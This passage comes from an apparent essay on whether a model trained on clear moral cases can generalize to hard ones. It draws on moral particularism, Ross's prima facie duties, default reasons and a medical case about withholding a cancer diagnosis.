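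The number of terms in a rule is a poor guide to whether a learner will adopt it. The cancelling rule needs an extra term of −1 for the group of three, but it is the simpler of the two to state in words: a promise counts for nothing if someone extracted it by a threat. Whether a model would generalize this way depends on which rules its training makes easy to learn, and reflection on the structure of reasons cannot settle that.

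### Moving the context into the features

Atomists can avoid interaction terms by describing the features more fully. "Misleading someone outside a bluffing game" has a fixed weight of −2 and "misleading someone in a bluffing game" has a fixed weight of +1, so the weights can be added again. But this doesn't make the learner's task easier, because instead of a weight of −2 and an interaction of +3, it now has to learn two weights and when each applies.

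The same is true on a larger scale. If the weight of each of the 20 features depends on four of the others, each feature needs 2⁴ = 16 versions, which makes a list of 320 fixed weights. That might be manageable, and according to the seminar handout on Dancy's view, his examples probably involve no more than three or four such conditions. If each weight depends on all 19 other features, each feature needs 524,288 versions and the list has 10,485,760 entries. This is ten times the number of terms in the full interaction rule, because the list also includes how to divide each total among the features present.

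In the extreme, a feature that includes the whole situation is no use to a learner, because it never occurs in a second case.

Another way to preserve additivity is to apply it only to ultimate reasons. In Horty's example, an additivist can say that heat and rain matter only because they make running miserable, so the misery is the only ultimate reason against the run. Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends an additive view of goodness that begins with ultimate bearers of value, such as being free from pain. This view may be right about what ultimately matters, but, as with Crisp's virtues and vices, a learner would still have to work out the ultimate reason from the circumstances, and the circumstances interact in that calculation.

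These numbers also affect the coverage bound, which multiplies the error rate on easy examples by the coverage factor. Suppose that each feature's weight depends on four others and that the training examples cover all 320 versions equally. If each hard case requires judging six versions in a fixed order, and each version comes up equally often across hard cases, the coverage factor is 6. A model that makes mistakes on 1 percent of the examples then has at most a 6 percent chance of getting at least one of the six wrong, provided its chance of error on a version is the same wherever that version occurs. It would still need the further skill of weighing the six against each other.

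If the relevant context is the whole case, no easy case has the same context as a hard one, and the theorem of He and colleagues no longer applies. The model could still succeed, because a hard case may closely resemble several easy ones without matching any of them exactly. Whether that resemblance is enough depends on the learner.

### Whether reasons make sense without a rule

Some particularists go beyond holism and say that verdicts are uncodifiable, meaning that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a situation, with their valences and weights, combine to make acts right or wrong. Berker attributes both holism and this further claim to Dancy and Little. He argues that anyone who accepts both no longer has a coherent idea of what a reason is.

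He begins with an analogy from physics. In a simple Newtonian world, the gravitational pull of one particle on another depends only on their masses and positions, and the total force on a particle is the sum of the pulls. If the pull between two particles could vanish or reverse when others were present, and there were no formula for combining the pulls, it would be unclear what it meant to say that one particle pulls another to the left. It couldn't mean that the second would move left if nothing else acted on it, because the pull might then be different. Nor could it mean that the pull contributes to a total force towards the left, because the total isn't a sum and the pull might contribute in the other direction.

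Berker thinks particularists have the same trouble defining reasons. Holists can't define a reason for an act as a fact that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. Whether lying would be wrong if nothing else mattered doesn't vary from case to case, so on this definition lying would have to count the same way everywhere, contrary to holism. They also can't define a reason as a fact whose removal would make the act less right, because removing one fact may change how the others count. In Dancy's example, friendship may be a reason to do something for a friend, although doing it for someone who is not a friend might be even better.

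The remaining definition is the natural one, on which a reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act or contributes to making it right. Berker replies that this makes sense only if the way of combining reasons is "quasi-additive," meaning that reasons for an act always strengthen the overall case for it and reasons against always weaken it. The formula r₁² + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the weights of two reasons, is not quasi-additive. If the first reason counts against the act with a weight of −3, squaring that weight adds 9 to the case for the act. Berker doubts that particularists can know that the true way of combining reasons is quasi-additive while insisting that nobody could ever write it down.

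A particularist might say that reasons combine by one quasi-additive formula in some situations and by another in others, with no rule for when each applies. Berker objects that switching between well-behaved formulas can produce a badly behaved one. Suppose the total is normally r₁ + r₂ but is 500 lower when r₁ is exactly 10. Then a reason with value 10 favors the act but lowers the total by 490.

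Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that this happens only with certain formulas. Suppose the only variation is that reasons against an act sometimes count double. A reason against the act then contributes negatively whether or not it is doubled, and a particularist can know this without knowing when the doubling occurs. Lechler also questions whether particularists need to know anything about the formula as a whole. If reasons have contributed in line with their valence in every situation particularists have considered so far, that may be enough to justify expecting the same elsewhere.

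Doubling is safe only if a reason for the act can't cause it. If a reason for the act with a weight of 1 makes a reason against it with a weight of −10 count double, the total falls from −10 to −19. Lechler also answers this, by distinguishing a reason's direct contribution from its effects on other reasons. In her example, someone deciding whether to go to a bar with live music learns that the musicians are bad, which counts against going. Then she learns that they play folk music, which she doesn't much like. That is another reason against going, but she minds bad playing less in folk music. If the bad playing first scores −5 and then only −2, and the folk music itself scores −1, the total rises from −5 to −3, even though the folk music counts directly against going. Lechler thinks this is what Dancy has in mind when he compares reasons to rats, since two rats supposedly on the same side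 may turn and fight each other.

Lechler's distinction seems to rescue the notion of a reason, though it creates some difficulty for the more radical particularist. Saying that folk music contributes −1 directly and +3 by weakening another reason gives a fairly orderly account of how the reasons combine. Lechler concedes that Dancy is unlikely to commit to a limited number of well-behaved formulas, because Dancy wants to allow more variation.

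If Berker is right, the pessimist about moral training can't rely on both uncodifiable verdicts and premise 2, which is a claim about reasons. Berker suggests that particularists could stop talking about individual reasons and hold that the whole situation determines the verdict directly, in a way nobody can codify. This would support premise 3 much better than holism does, since there would be no parts to learn. But Berker points out that particularists would then have to give up Dancy's case for their view, which begins with reasons that change their valence. If Lechler is right, uncodifiable verdicts are compatible with talk of reasons, but this is no evidence that verdicts are uncodifiable.

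### Scales with changing weights

Dancy thinks holism is incompatible with the picture of weighing reasons on a kitchen scale, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is in the pan. But Tucker (2022) points out in *A Holist Balance Scale* that we can use a scale even though an object's weight can change. Objects weigh less in space than on the ground, and a person weighs slightly less when the Moon is overhead. Scales work because weight depends on a few circumstances and stays the same as long as those do.

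On Tucker's account, every feature that can be a reason has a default weight apart from any context and an embedded weight in a particular case. Enablers, disablers and similar conditions explain any difference between the two. To judge an act, one first uses the context to find the embedded weights and then adds them up. Anna's promise to Ben has a substantial default weight, but if threats disable promises, its embedded weight is zero.

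This account also covers some cases in which reasons seem not to add up. Suppose that benefiting Bert alone has a weight of 10, and so does benefiting Ernie alone, but benefiting both has a weight of only 18. Tucker proposes that each benefit reduces the other's weight to 9, which gives the total of 18. In other cases, adding the reasons would count the same thing twice. That an act would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are both reasons against it, but they shouldn't be added together. Likewise, the top 60 percent and the bottom 60 percent of a phone don't add up to 120 percent of its weight, because they share the middle fifth.

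The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that a holist could escape any counterexample in this way by choosing convenient weights. Tucker replies that the choice is constrained, because a condition that changes weights in one case has to do so in a wide range of others. If benefits to Bert and Ernie reduce each other's weight, benefits to other people should too. This is a good reply, because any total can be written as a sum. One could equally describe the 18 as 10 + 10 with an interaction of −2. For both a moral theory and a learner, the important question is whether a modest set of conditions gives the right weights across many cases.

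Tucker thinks the set of conditions that must stay fixed for a reason to keep its weight is finite. Otherwise, he argues, "weight" is a poor metaphor. Someone who believes that moral verdicts can't be codified can accept this and drop the metaphor. So Tucker has shown what weighing requires, but not that moral judgment is weighing.

People are often surer that an act is permissible than they are of how much each reason weighs, so Tucker proposes starting from those verdicts and inferring the weights that would best explain them, as physicists infer the properties of electrons from what they can observe. A model has to do something similar when its labels give only verdicts. Tucker warns that this method can overestimate a reason's default weight when a helpful condition is present in every case considered, as it is in a training set where every promise is freely made.

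### Words whose meaning depends on context

The bluff that scores +1 can be described in two ways. Misleading someone may keep its value of −2 while the combination adds 3, or misleading someone may itself be worth +1 in a game. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, attributes the first kind of description to Moore, for whom the parts of a whole keep their intrinsic value. Dancy defends the second, on which even intrinsic value can change with context. He argues from an essential link between values and reasons. If they are linked this way, it is odd to say that misleading another player is still bad in a game where nobody has any reason not to do it. As with the two descriptions of the murderer's punishment, a model trained on verdicts would have no evidence for one over the other.

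In the same paper, Dancy applies his view to the meaning of sentences. Many words contribute something different in different sentences. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and "big" requires a different size for a mouse than for an elephant. Meaning can still be compositional, because a rule can take the context as part of its input, as the rules of a programming language take the program's state. Anyone who knows the rules can understand "my big mouse frightened your small elephant" the first time they hear it.

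Other words, such as "open", are harder to bring under a rule. Opening a tin takes a tool, opening a bank account takes identity papers, and opening a debate takes a speech. A dictionary can list such uses, but people also understand new ones that no dictionary contains. Dancy concludes that particularism is true of meaning too, so that what a word contributes to a sentence can vary as reasons do. Philosophers who develop this idea regard knowing a language as a practical skill rather than knowledge of a fixed meaning for each word.

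The comparison raises a difficulty for premise 3 whichever account of meaning is right. If rules that take context into account are enough, people can learn how parts combine even when the parts vary with context. If Dancy is right that no such rules are available, people understand new sentences without them. Either way, the variability of the parts doesn't imply that a learner can't handle new combinations.

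Language differs from ethics, however, in the evidence available to learners. Children learn from complicated sentences as well as simple ones, because the people around them use both. They soon discover when they have misunderstood a request, because they bring the wrong thing or somebody corrects them. Competent speakers also usually agree about what a new sentence means, whereas people who agree about every simpler case of promises and threats may still disagree about whether Anna should hand over the van.

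## What makes a moral case hard

People who agree about promises, threats and Clara's predicament taken separately can still disagree about Anna's van. According to Premise 3, this sort of difficulty arises because reasons change one another's force. Moral cases can also be hard in several other ways, and training on clear cases should help with some kinds of difficulty more than others.

Mathematics problems are usually hard because they have many steps or because the solver can't see which step to take. Once someone has found a solution, others can check it line by line. Some moral cases are hard in the same ways, but others stay hard even when everyone involved knows all the relevant facts.

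### Long chains of inference

A businessman gives a charity £20,000. A former employee then tells the trustees that he owed this money to her and her colleagues as wages. The trustees agree that they should return it if he had no right to give it away. To find out, they have to read the employment contracts, establish when his company became insolvent, and work out who had the first claim on its funds.

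Only the last step is a moral one, and it is easy. Training on clear moral cases should teach the model that step, and the other steps belong to law and accounting, where people can check many of the answers. The model would generalize by recombining familiar steps. It might still fail as small models did on lists and trees, because errors accumulate and practice on single steps may not prepare it for a chain. Nothing about moral reasons makes these problems worse. A developer could write such cases backwards, deciding first who owned the money and then writing the documents, so that the correct answer is known from the start.

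### Features that are easy to miss

An elderly man comes into a bank to add his nephew to his account. The papers are in order. The nephew answers every question the clerk asks his uncle, and the uncle glances at him before he signs. Anyone who notices this will agree that the clerk should speak to the uncle alone, but a busy clerk may not notice.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call the ability to pick out the facts that matter "moral sensitivity". They surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Almost all used scenarios in which someone had already highlighted the relevant features, and by their count only one gave models a raw stream of information to search. The relevant features are also already picked out in Anna's first case, which consists of a promise, a failure to keep it and a poor excuse.

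Examples like that give a learner no practice in noticing. The same gap appeared in the problem about the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, where the models had practised both techniques but not the step of recasting the question. Elicitation might work better here than recombination, because a pretrained model has probably read a good deal about relatives who exploit old people, and labels on clear cases might lead it to use that knowledge. A developer can also train noticing directly, with cases that bury the revealing detail in a long and otherwise dull account. Such cases are hard to solve but easy to label, because the writer knows what the detail is.

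### Features that may have lost their usual force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes several awkward promises that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge put to Ross in 1932. In one, Chuck promises to replace a string on Peter's violin by four o'clock the next day, but Peter then contracts an illness that will prevent him from ever using the violin again. In another, Richard takes pity on a rich miser who is pretending to be a pauper and promises him $100. Neither Chuck nor Richard seems bound to keep his promise.

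Ross answered that Chuck and Peter both assumed the promise would lapse in such circumstances, and that the miser had broken an implied agreement to tell the truth. On his account, the duty to keep promises never loses its force, but in these cases no binding promise remains. A holist would say that the illness and the fraud disable the promise. On either account, a learner has to recognise when a promise no longer counts.

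Both cases are easy, though. Most people see at once that Chuck can leave the string alone, just as they see that bluffing at poker is acceptable. A change of valence doesn't make a case hard by itself. A case becomes hard when it is unclear whether the valence has changed, for example if Peter's doctors think he may play again in ten years, or if the miser was poor when he asked for the money and hid only that he expected an inheritance.

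Training on clear cases should help if the usual reason fails in some of them. A model could then learn the condition under which it fails and apply it elsewhere, which is a form of recombination. For conditions that no example illustrates, the model would have to rely on what it learned about promises in pretraining, and the labels could at best elicit that knowledge. Of the difficulties described here, premise 2 is about this one.

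### Known reasons with no agreed weights

Someone has promised to drive a friend to a job interview. As she leaves, she finds her elderly neighbour on the stairs, unhurt after a fall but frightened. He begs her to stay until his son arrives in an hour, and there's nobody else to ask. If she stays, her friend will miss the interview. She is sure that the promise still counts and that her neighbour's fear counts too, and she knows which act each favors, but she doesn't know which matters more.

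A model can learn from clear cases which way each reason counts. It can also learn how to weigh reasons of very unequal importance, since nearly everyone would break a trivial promise to save a life and nearly everyone would keep a serious promise despite a trivial request. Recombination can therefore identify the right reasons, but the clear cases do not supply a rule for combining them when they are closer in importance. Elicitation might bring out a sense of proportion that the model picked up from its training text, but without known correct answers, a developer would find it hard to tell whether the model's judgments were good or merely confident.

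### Disagreement about the values themselves

Suppose a town can sell a remote, ancient wood to a quarrying company and spend the money on a clinic. Nobody visits the wood, and no animal would suffer if it were destroyed. Some councillors think the wood is valuable in itself. Others think nothing has value unless it makes a difference to some creature's life, so they see no reason to keep it.

More facts about the wood wouldn't settle this. Snoswell and colleagues use "reasonable pluralism" for circumstances in which reasonable people may reasonably disagree, and they argue that questions in these circumstances often have no single correct answer. If so, training on easy cases can't teach a model the correct verdict, because there isn't one. Labels on cases where all the councillors agree fit both views equally well, and a label on the case of the wood mainly shows which view the annotator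 holds. A model might still learn to explain the opposing positions fairly, but that is a separate ability and needs its own test. Only 10 of the 69 surveyed papers checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference answer.

### A request to withhold a diagnosis

Real cases often involve more than one of these difficulties. *Family requests to withhold the truth from patient*, a teaching case from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, concerns Mrs Kwok, who is 88 and goes into hospital with abdominal pain and vomiting. Tests show that a cancer is blocking her bowel. Her doctor, Dr Leung, finds her asleep and tells her eldest son, who doesn't want to upset her and asks him not to tell her. A surgeon recommends removing the growth but won't operate unless she agrees to it herself. Dr Leung is unsure whether to tell her.

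Doctors are familiar with requests like the son's. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, a 2026 study based on physicians' accounts, the most often reported source of moral conflict was withholding information at a family's request. The question "should Dr Leung tell her?" contains several smaller questions, although it looks like a direct clash between kindness and honesty.

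| Smaller question | Answer in Mrs Kwok's case |
|---|---|
| Can she make her own medical decisions? | Yes. A geriatrician finds mild cognitive impairment but judges her able to decide about treatment. |
| Does she want to know? | She says no, and wants her son to decide everything. |
| Would the news harm her? | Her son fears that it would make her too anxious. The case gives no further evidence. |
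| Can her son consent to surgery for her? | No. Under Hong Kong's professional code she must receive a proper explanation, understand it and agree. |
| May the doctor lie to her? | No, though he may hold back information that she doesn't want. |

Tse Chun Yan, a former chairman of the ethics committee of Hong Kong's Hospital Authority, answers the last two questions in his commentary. He calls the dilemma "apparent" and recommends working through it step by step. The doctor should find out what Mrs Kwok already knows and how much more she wants to know, and involve her son. If both of them agree to the disclosure, it violates no ethical principle. If they don't, a senior clinician skilled at breaking bad news should explore their fears, correct any misconceptions and offer support. Tse writes that "at the end, one should be able to succeed."

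Other guidance supports him. In the World Medical Association's *Should We Inform The Patient?* (2022), a daughter asks a doctor not to tell her father, Luis, that his cancer has returned. The advice is to explain to her why Luis has to be told something, arrange an appointment with him, and ask him what he already knows and wants to know. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a severe brain cancer, likewise advises doctors to tell relatives that they won't lie to the patient, and to ask the patient who should receive the information. The American Medical Association considers it unacceptable to withhold information without a patient's knowledge or consent, except in some emergencies, but says doctors should honor a genuine request not to hear it and may deliver the news gradually.

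Cases like Luis's are therefore hard because they have many parts, rather than because their reasons are difficult to weigh. Nobody has yet asked Luis what he wants, and his answer may remove the conflict. Someone who weighed his daughter's fears against his right to know would be working on the wrong problem. Splitting the case into parts solves it, much as it solves John's bill, and a model could learn the parts from clear examples. The model would also have to realise that it should ask Luis, and Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers that tested whether models can tell when they need more information.

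Tse's optimism about the harder version is less well supported. Suppose Mrs Kwok listens patiently to the senior clinician but doesn't change her mind. She knows she is ill and that a surgeon wants to operate. She will have the operation if her son thinks it best, but she refuses to hear what is wrong with her. Suppose also that everyone is satisfied that she means it, that the news would distress her but not endanger her, and that the blockage leaves no time for more conversations.

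Does respect for her still count in favor of telling her? Normally it does, because people need information to run their own lives. *The Ethics of Truth-Telling in Health-Care Settings* points out that people can also use their autonomy to delegate a decision, and that forcing the truth on someone who isn't ready may damage her relationship with her doctors and family. A holist can say that her refusal has turned a reason for telling her into a reason against it. An atomist can say that respect always favors following her considered wishes, which usually means informing her but here means keeping quiet. Though they describe the case differently, both can agree that respect for her wishes now counts against telling her.

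The surgeon's worry remains. If the patient doesn't know what the operation is for, she can't properly agree to it, and she will wake up with a large wound that nobody has explained to her. This is a reason to tell her, and her refusal doesn't cancel it. The doctors now know the relevant facts and which option each consideration favors, but they still have to decide which consideration matters more.

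Official rules on this differ from place to place. Tse reads the Hong Kong code as requiring that she be informed before surgery. The advice in Luis's case allows a patient to decline the information if he consents to the procedure and accepts the risk of complications. *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan*, a review of court decisions, reports that doctors there had no legal duty to tell patients they had cancer, but did have to tell the family if they didn't tell the patient. Dr Leung can learn from a rule what he may lawfully do, but not whether the rule strikes the right balance.

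Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing up a task is useful even when some parts need judgment, so long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Mrs Kwok's case partly meets that condition. Her doctors reduced a confused question about kindness and honesty to one comparison that they can state exactly. But that comparison isn't obviously easier than the original question, and clear cases about capacity, consent and lying don't contain the answer to it.

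### Ross on duties and verdicts

Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) gives a reason to expect this pattern throughout ethics. Ross distinguished a prima facie duty, such as keeping a promise or relieving distress, from a person's actual duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature that would make it an actual duty, provided nothing else about it mattered morally. Such features play much the same part as contributory reasons. In the driver's case, the promise and the neighbour's distress each create a prima facie duty, and her actual duty depends on the whole situation.

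Ross gave an optimistic account of how people learn moral principles from easy cases. He thought the general principles of prima facie duty were self-evident, as the axioms of geometry are, though not from birth, only to people mature enough to consider them properly. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that two balls and two more make four, and comes to see that this holds for any two and two. In the same way, Ross argued, people first see that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is, and finally that it is in the nature of a promise that keeping it is prima facie right.

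Ross classed verdicts about particular acts as "probable opinion". An act usually has some features that tend to make it right and others that tend to make it wrong. Even if we knew how strongly each feature was present, he argued, no principle would let us deduce whether the act was right on the whole. He compared the judgment to deciding how beautiful a poem is, which nobody does by logical reasoning from its particular beauties and defects. He added that any act will probably affect many people in ways we can't foresee, so some of our uncertainty comes from ignorance of the facts.

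Ross also contrasted moral cases with mathematics. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its other properties. He concluded that mathematical objects never have characteristics that tend in opposite directions, whereas acts always do. The contrast seems overdrawn, since deposits raise a bank balance and withdrawals lower it. The difference that matters for his argument is that arithmetic has a rule for finding the total, while he believed that ethics has none.

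Ross's example of a promise shows how much depends on the missing rule. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and the other consequences are equal. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, the promise should be broken. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it, but he didn't say how much greater, and he denied that anyone could measure good exactly.

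Suppose that breaking the promise is right only when the extra good, g, exceeds some threshold t. Annotators agree that the promise should be kept whenever g is below 50 and broken whenever g is above 5,000. A developer collects 100,000 of these clear cases. Every value of t from 50 to 5,000 fits all of the labels, so the labels don't determine which value is right, and the hard cases are exactly those where g falls in that range. If the model settles on 4,000 when the correct threshold is 100, it will wrongly keep promises when breaking them would help other people a great deal.

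Atomism is true throughout this example, because the promise always counts in favor of keeping it and the extra good always counts in favor of breaking it. The holist's objection that reasons change direction from case to case therefore doesn't apply, but training on clear cases still leaves the hard ones undecided.

The philosopher John Rawls objected that without reasonable criteria for weighing principles against one another, a theory like Ross's is "but half a conception". Ross in effect replied that his rivals need such criteria too. If both knowledge and pleasure are good, someone who wants to produce the most good must still compare them, and can only offer an opinion about which is the greater good. Reducing all duties to a single duty removes the need for weighing only if there is also only one kind of good.

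Ross still argued that people who reflect carefully on the features of an act are more likely to do their duty than people who act on a whim, even though they can't be certain of it. He also thought that some duties are generally more stringent than others, and that not harming people usually comes before helping them. A learner could pick up rough priorities like these from clear cases and be right more often than chance, but it might not be right often enough to be trusted with Mrs Kwok's case.

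### The obstacle from weighing and the obstacle from holism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism, Ross appears to be a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument about training is false, because promises and the other grounds of duty always count the same way. Pessimism about hard cases survives, though, because the verdict still doesn't follow from those grounds by any rule that a learner could acquire. A pessimist could drop holism and argue instead from the lack of a rule for weighing the grounds.

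It is therefore easy to confuse two obstacles. Because of holism, a learner may not know whether a familiar feature counts in a new case, or which way it counts. Even a learner that knows all of this may have trouble with weighing, that is, with judging which side is stronger. The case of the frightened neighbour involves only the weighing problem. If Ben had threatened Anna and nobody else had been relying on the van, her case would involve only the holism problem, since little would remain to weigh once she had decided whether the threat cancels the promise. When Clara is also relying on the van, the case can involve both, because someone who thinks her reliance restores part of the promise's force must then decide how much, and whether it outweighs Anna's reasons for keeping the van.

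Removing one obstacle leaves the other in place. Even if the driver knew every condition under which promises lose their force, she could not work out from that alone whether to stay with her neighbour. Anna could not learn from an agreed ranking of duties whether a promise made under threat belongs in it.

A developer could find out which obstacle is causing trouble by asking annotators to mark each feature of a case as counting for the act, against it or neither way, and then to give their overall judgment. If they disagree about the features, holism may be part of the explanation, and more examples of enablers and disablers might help. Such examples would not help where annotators agree about every feature and still give opposite verdicts. The method is imperfect, because an annotator who gives a coerced promise a tiny weight will mark it differently from one who gives it none, even though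 they agree about what Anna should do.

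## Learning from settled cases without exceptionless principles

Children learn the words "right" and "wrong" mostly from easy cases, such as a snatched toy that belongs to somebody else. As adults, they sometimes judge new cases well. According to premise 4 of the argument from holism, a learner could generalize from easy moral cases to hard ones only by relying on parts with a fixed contribution. People seem to be a counterexample. To keep the premise, a pessimist has to show that what people learn does have parts with a fixed contribution, or that their judgment about hard cases comes from somewhere else.

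### The argument that learning needs a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, begin with the way moral judgments respond to descriptive information, which is information that can be stated without moral words. Suppose you learn that an act broke a promise, and you judge it wrong. Then you learn that breaking the promise was the only way to save a life, and you judge the act right. Later you learn that many more people died as a result, and you judge it wrong again.

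Their case against particularism runs roughly as follows.

1. People learn to use the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new acts on the basis of descriptive information, and other people recognise many of these uses as correct.
3. They could do this only if right acts have a descriptive pattern in common, which the examples displayed.
4. If there is such a pattern, there is a moral principle, even if nobody has yet written it down.

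Step 3 is the disputed one. To see its appeal, suppose someone draws lots to decide which objects in a house are "glims". A child could memorise a thousand glims and would still have to guess about the next object, because the glims have nothing in common except the name. If right acts were like that, moral education would not help with a new case.

Many particularists think that the moral is "shapeless", meaning that right acts have nothing in common that anyone could pick out in purely descriptive terms. On a modest reading, understanding moral words isn't enough to reveal a pattern, though someone who knew which acts were right might still discover one by studying them. On a bolder reading, there is no pattern to discover. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, only the bolder claim excludes principles, and reflection on moral concepts seems unable to establish it. Tsu,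 in *Shapelessness and predication*, argues that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument against shapelessness either, so particularism remains a live option.

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) answers critics who hold that because people acquire moral concepts from instances, the instances must be similar in ways that only a generalist can accept. Dancy argues that this does not follow. Right acts might, for example, resemble one another in being favored by the reasons, without sharing any descriptive feature. But a learner who meets a new act has only the descriptive facts to go on, and must somehow work out from them whether it resembles the others in this way.

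The pessimist faces a problem whichever side of this dispute is right. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, verdicts follow a pattern that people learn from a limited number of examples, and a model might learn it too. If Dancy is right, people learn to judge new cases without any such pattern, so premise 4 is false of them. The pessimist's best reply is that people don't learn from easy cases alone. They also argue about hard ones, regret some of their decisions, and hear other people's objections. So human learning shows that finite experience can be enough, but it is weaker evidence that clear cases alone can be.

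### Skill, resemblance and rules

Particularists still need to explain what a learner acquires, if not a principle. Nate Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, concedes that particularism would face a serious objection if it could not make sense of moral education, and turns to Dewey's ideas about education for help.

One account treats moral competence as a form of perception or a skill. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, held that a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, not by applying universal principles. Dancy once called the good person's capacity a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. Perception can't fully explain moral competence, because people also judge acts they are only considering and hypothetical cases, which the labelled examples in a training set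 usually are. Generalists add that judging a case immediately doesn't show that no rule is involved. English speakers hear immediately that a sentence is ungrammatical, often without being able to say why, yet grammar may still be governed by rules.

A related idea from psychology is that people classify things partly by comparing them with typical examples, or prototypes. The evidence includes the fact that people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin. A learner might likewise compare a new act with a typical broken promise, a typical theft and a typical kindness. This needs no exceptionless principle, but it does need a sense of which similarities matter. Both of Anna's cases involve a promise, a van and a neighbour, but the second also resembles extortion, because Ben uses a threat to get what he wants. A learner who simply counts shared features may conclude that Anna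 is still bound by her promise. The learner must already understand how threats affect promises to see that the threat matters more than the van and the neighbour together.

Any finite list of examples fits more than one rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrated this with an imagined pupil who has learned to add 2 but, on reaching 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is going on as before. Writing the rule down doesn't remove the problem, since the pupil has to interpret what is written. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's remarks to argue that practical wisdom can't be reduced completely to principles. The argument may well be sound, but it applies wherever anyone uses concepts, including in arithmetic. Training on easy problems sometimes works well in arithmetic, so the argument gives no reason to expect such training to do worse in ethics.

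McKeever and Ridge argue that the reliability of wise people supports the existence of moral principles. They think a person of practical wisdom judges correctly across a full range of new circumstances, and that she could do so only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of enablers and disablers act on them in regular ways. Critics reply that this sets too high a standard for wisdom. According to the Stanford entry, Schroeder thinks that more modest forms of wisdom need no exceptionless principles, and Leibowitz treats moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly new circumstances. On Leibowitz's view, a learner can generalize a good deal from familiar cases, but there is no guarantee of how far those generalizations will hold.

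### Default reasons

Anna's first case has countless features besides the broken promise: the day is a Saturday, the van may be white, and Ben lives nearby. Why should a learner conclude that the promise is what made her act wrong? Particularists make this question harder to answer by allowing almost anything to be a reason. Little thinks that any feature can matter morally in some context, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". Utilitarians can accept that shoelace color matters when it affects people's happiness, and everyone can accept that it matters if somebody has promised to wear red laces. But Little seems to make the stronger claim that the color can itself be a reason.

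In *Turning on Default Reasons*, McKeever and Ridge (2007) warn that holism "flattens" the moral landscape because it makes pain and shoelace colour look alike. Either can count for an act, against it, or not at all, depending on the context. Dancy replies that some reasons "arrive switched on". Pain is a default reason against an act, so it needs no enabler, though something may still disable it. Shoelace colour becomes a reason only when some other fact makes it one.

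McKeever and Ridge first object that every reason needs at least one enabler, since nobody has a reason to do what she can't do. Anna's promise, for example, gives her no reason to hand over a van that thieves took during the night. Dancy can reply by redefining a default reason as one that needs no enablers beyond those that every reason needs.

Their second objection is harder to answer. Suppose pleasure counts in favor of an act unless the pleasure is sadistic. One can call sadism a disabler, which leaves pleasure as a default reason, or call the absence of sadism an enabler, in which case pleasure is not a default reason. McKeever and Ridge argue that these descriptions say the same thing, because any reason that can be disabled needs the disabler to be absent. The only default reasons would then be those that nothing can disable, and a holist believes there are few or none of these.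 A holist could respond with Cullity's view that normal absences don't belong in an explanation. But McKeever and Ridge point out that learning that a pain is neither deserved nor part of some achievement can help a puzzled person understand why it counts against an act.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little distinguish normal cases from exceptional ones by what people must know to understand them. We can see why lying is wrong without thinking about games. But to understand why lying is acceptable in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, we have to know that the players agreed to such a game in a setting where lying normally counts against an act. McKeever and Ridge find this asymmetry plausible for pain. Someone who thinks that pain can count in favor of punishing a criminal must understand that pain is normally bad, while people who reject that theory of punishment fully understand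 the badness of pain. But McKeever and Ridge doubt that the asymmetry picks out the important reasons. The asymmetry is interesting when something that normally counts against an act can also count in its favor. On their view, deception never counts in favor of an act, yet it is obviously more central to morality than shoelace colour.

They do accept a practical reading, on which calling something a default reason reflects the circumstances in which people actually find themselves. They doubt that this reading is all particularists want, and would themselves give up the claim that nearly anything can be a reason. The practical reading seems to be enough for a learner, because the learner needs to attend to promises before shoelaces only in the kinds of situation it will meet.

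However, a default reason is not the same as a reason that usually counts. Väyrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that how often a default reason is undermined depends on contingent facts about the world. A model that has learned only that promises count in 99 percent of cases has learned a frequency in its training set, and that frequency could be very different among the cases people bring to it because they are troubled.

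### Principles that allow exceptions

Many generalizations are useful even though they have exceptions. Ravens are black, for example, although some are albinos. Lance and Little think moral principles are like this. "Lying is wrong" holds in certain privileged conditions, and a competent person can recognise when conditions are not privileged and what difference that makes.

Richard Holton suggests a different form, in which the principle about lying is that if an act is a lie, "and that's it", then the act is wrong. The added words mean that no other principle, given the facts at hand, supersedes this one. Principles of this form fit easy training cases closely. The label on Anna's first case amounts to the judgment that she broke a promise, that's it, and she did wrong. A model can learn this without learning anything about cases where another principle supersedes the one about promises,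 which doesn't apply there.

Thakral's *Moral principles as generics* compares moral principles to sentences such as "tigers are striped". On his view, principles may be fundamental to how people acquire moral knowledge but unsuitable for settling whether a particular act is right. Such generalizations vary greatly in how many exceptions they allow. For example, "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't. A learner who hears only the generalization can't tell how far to trust it in a new case.

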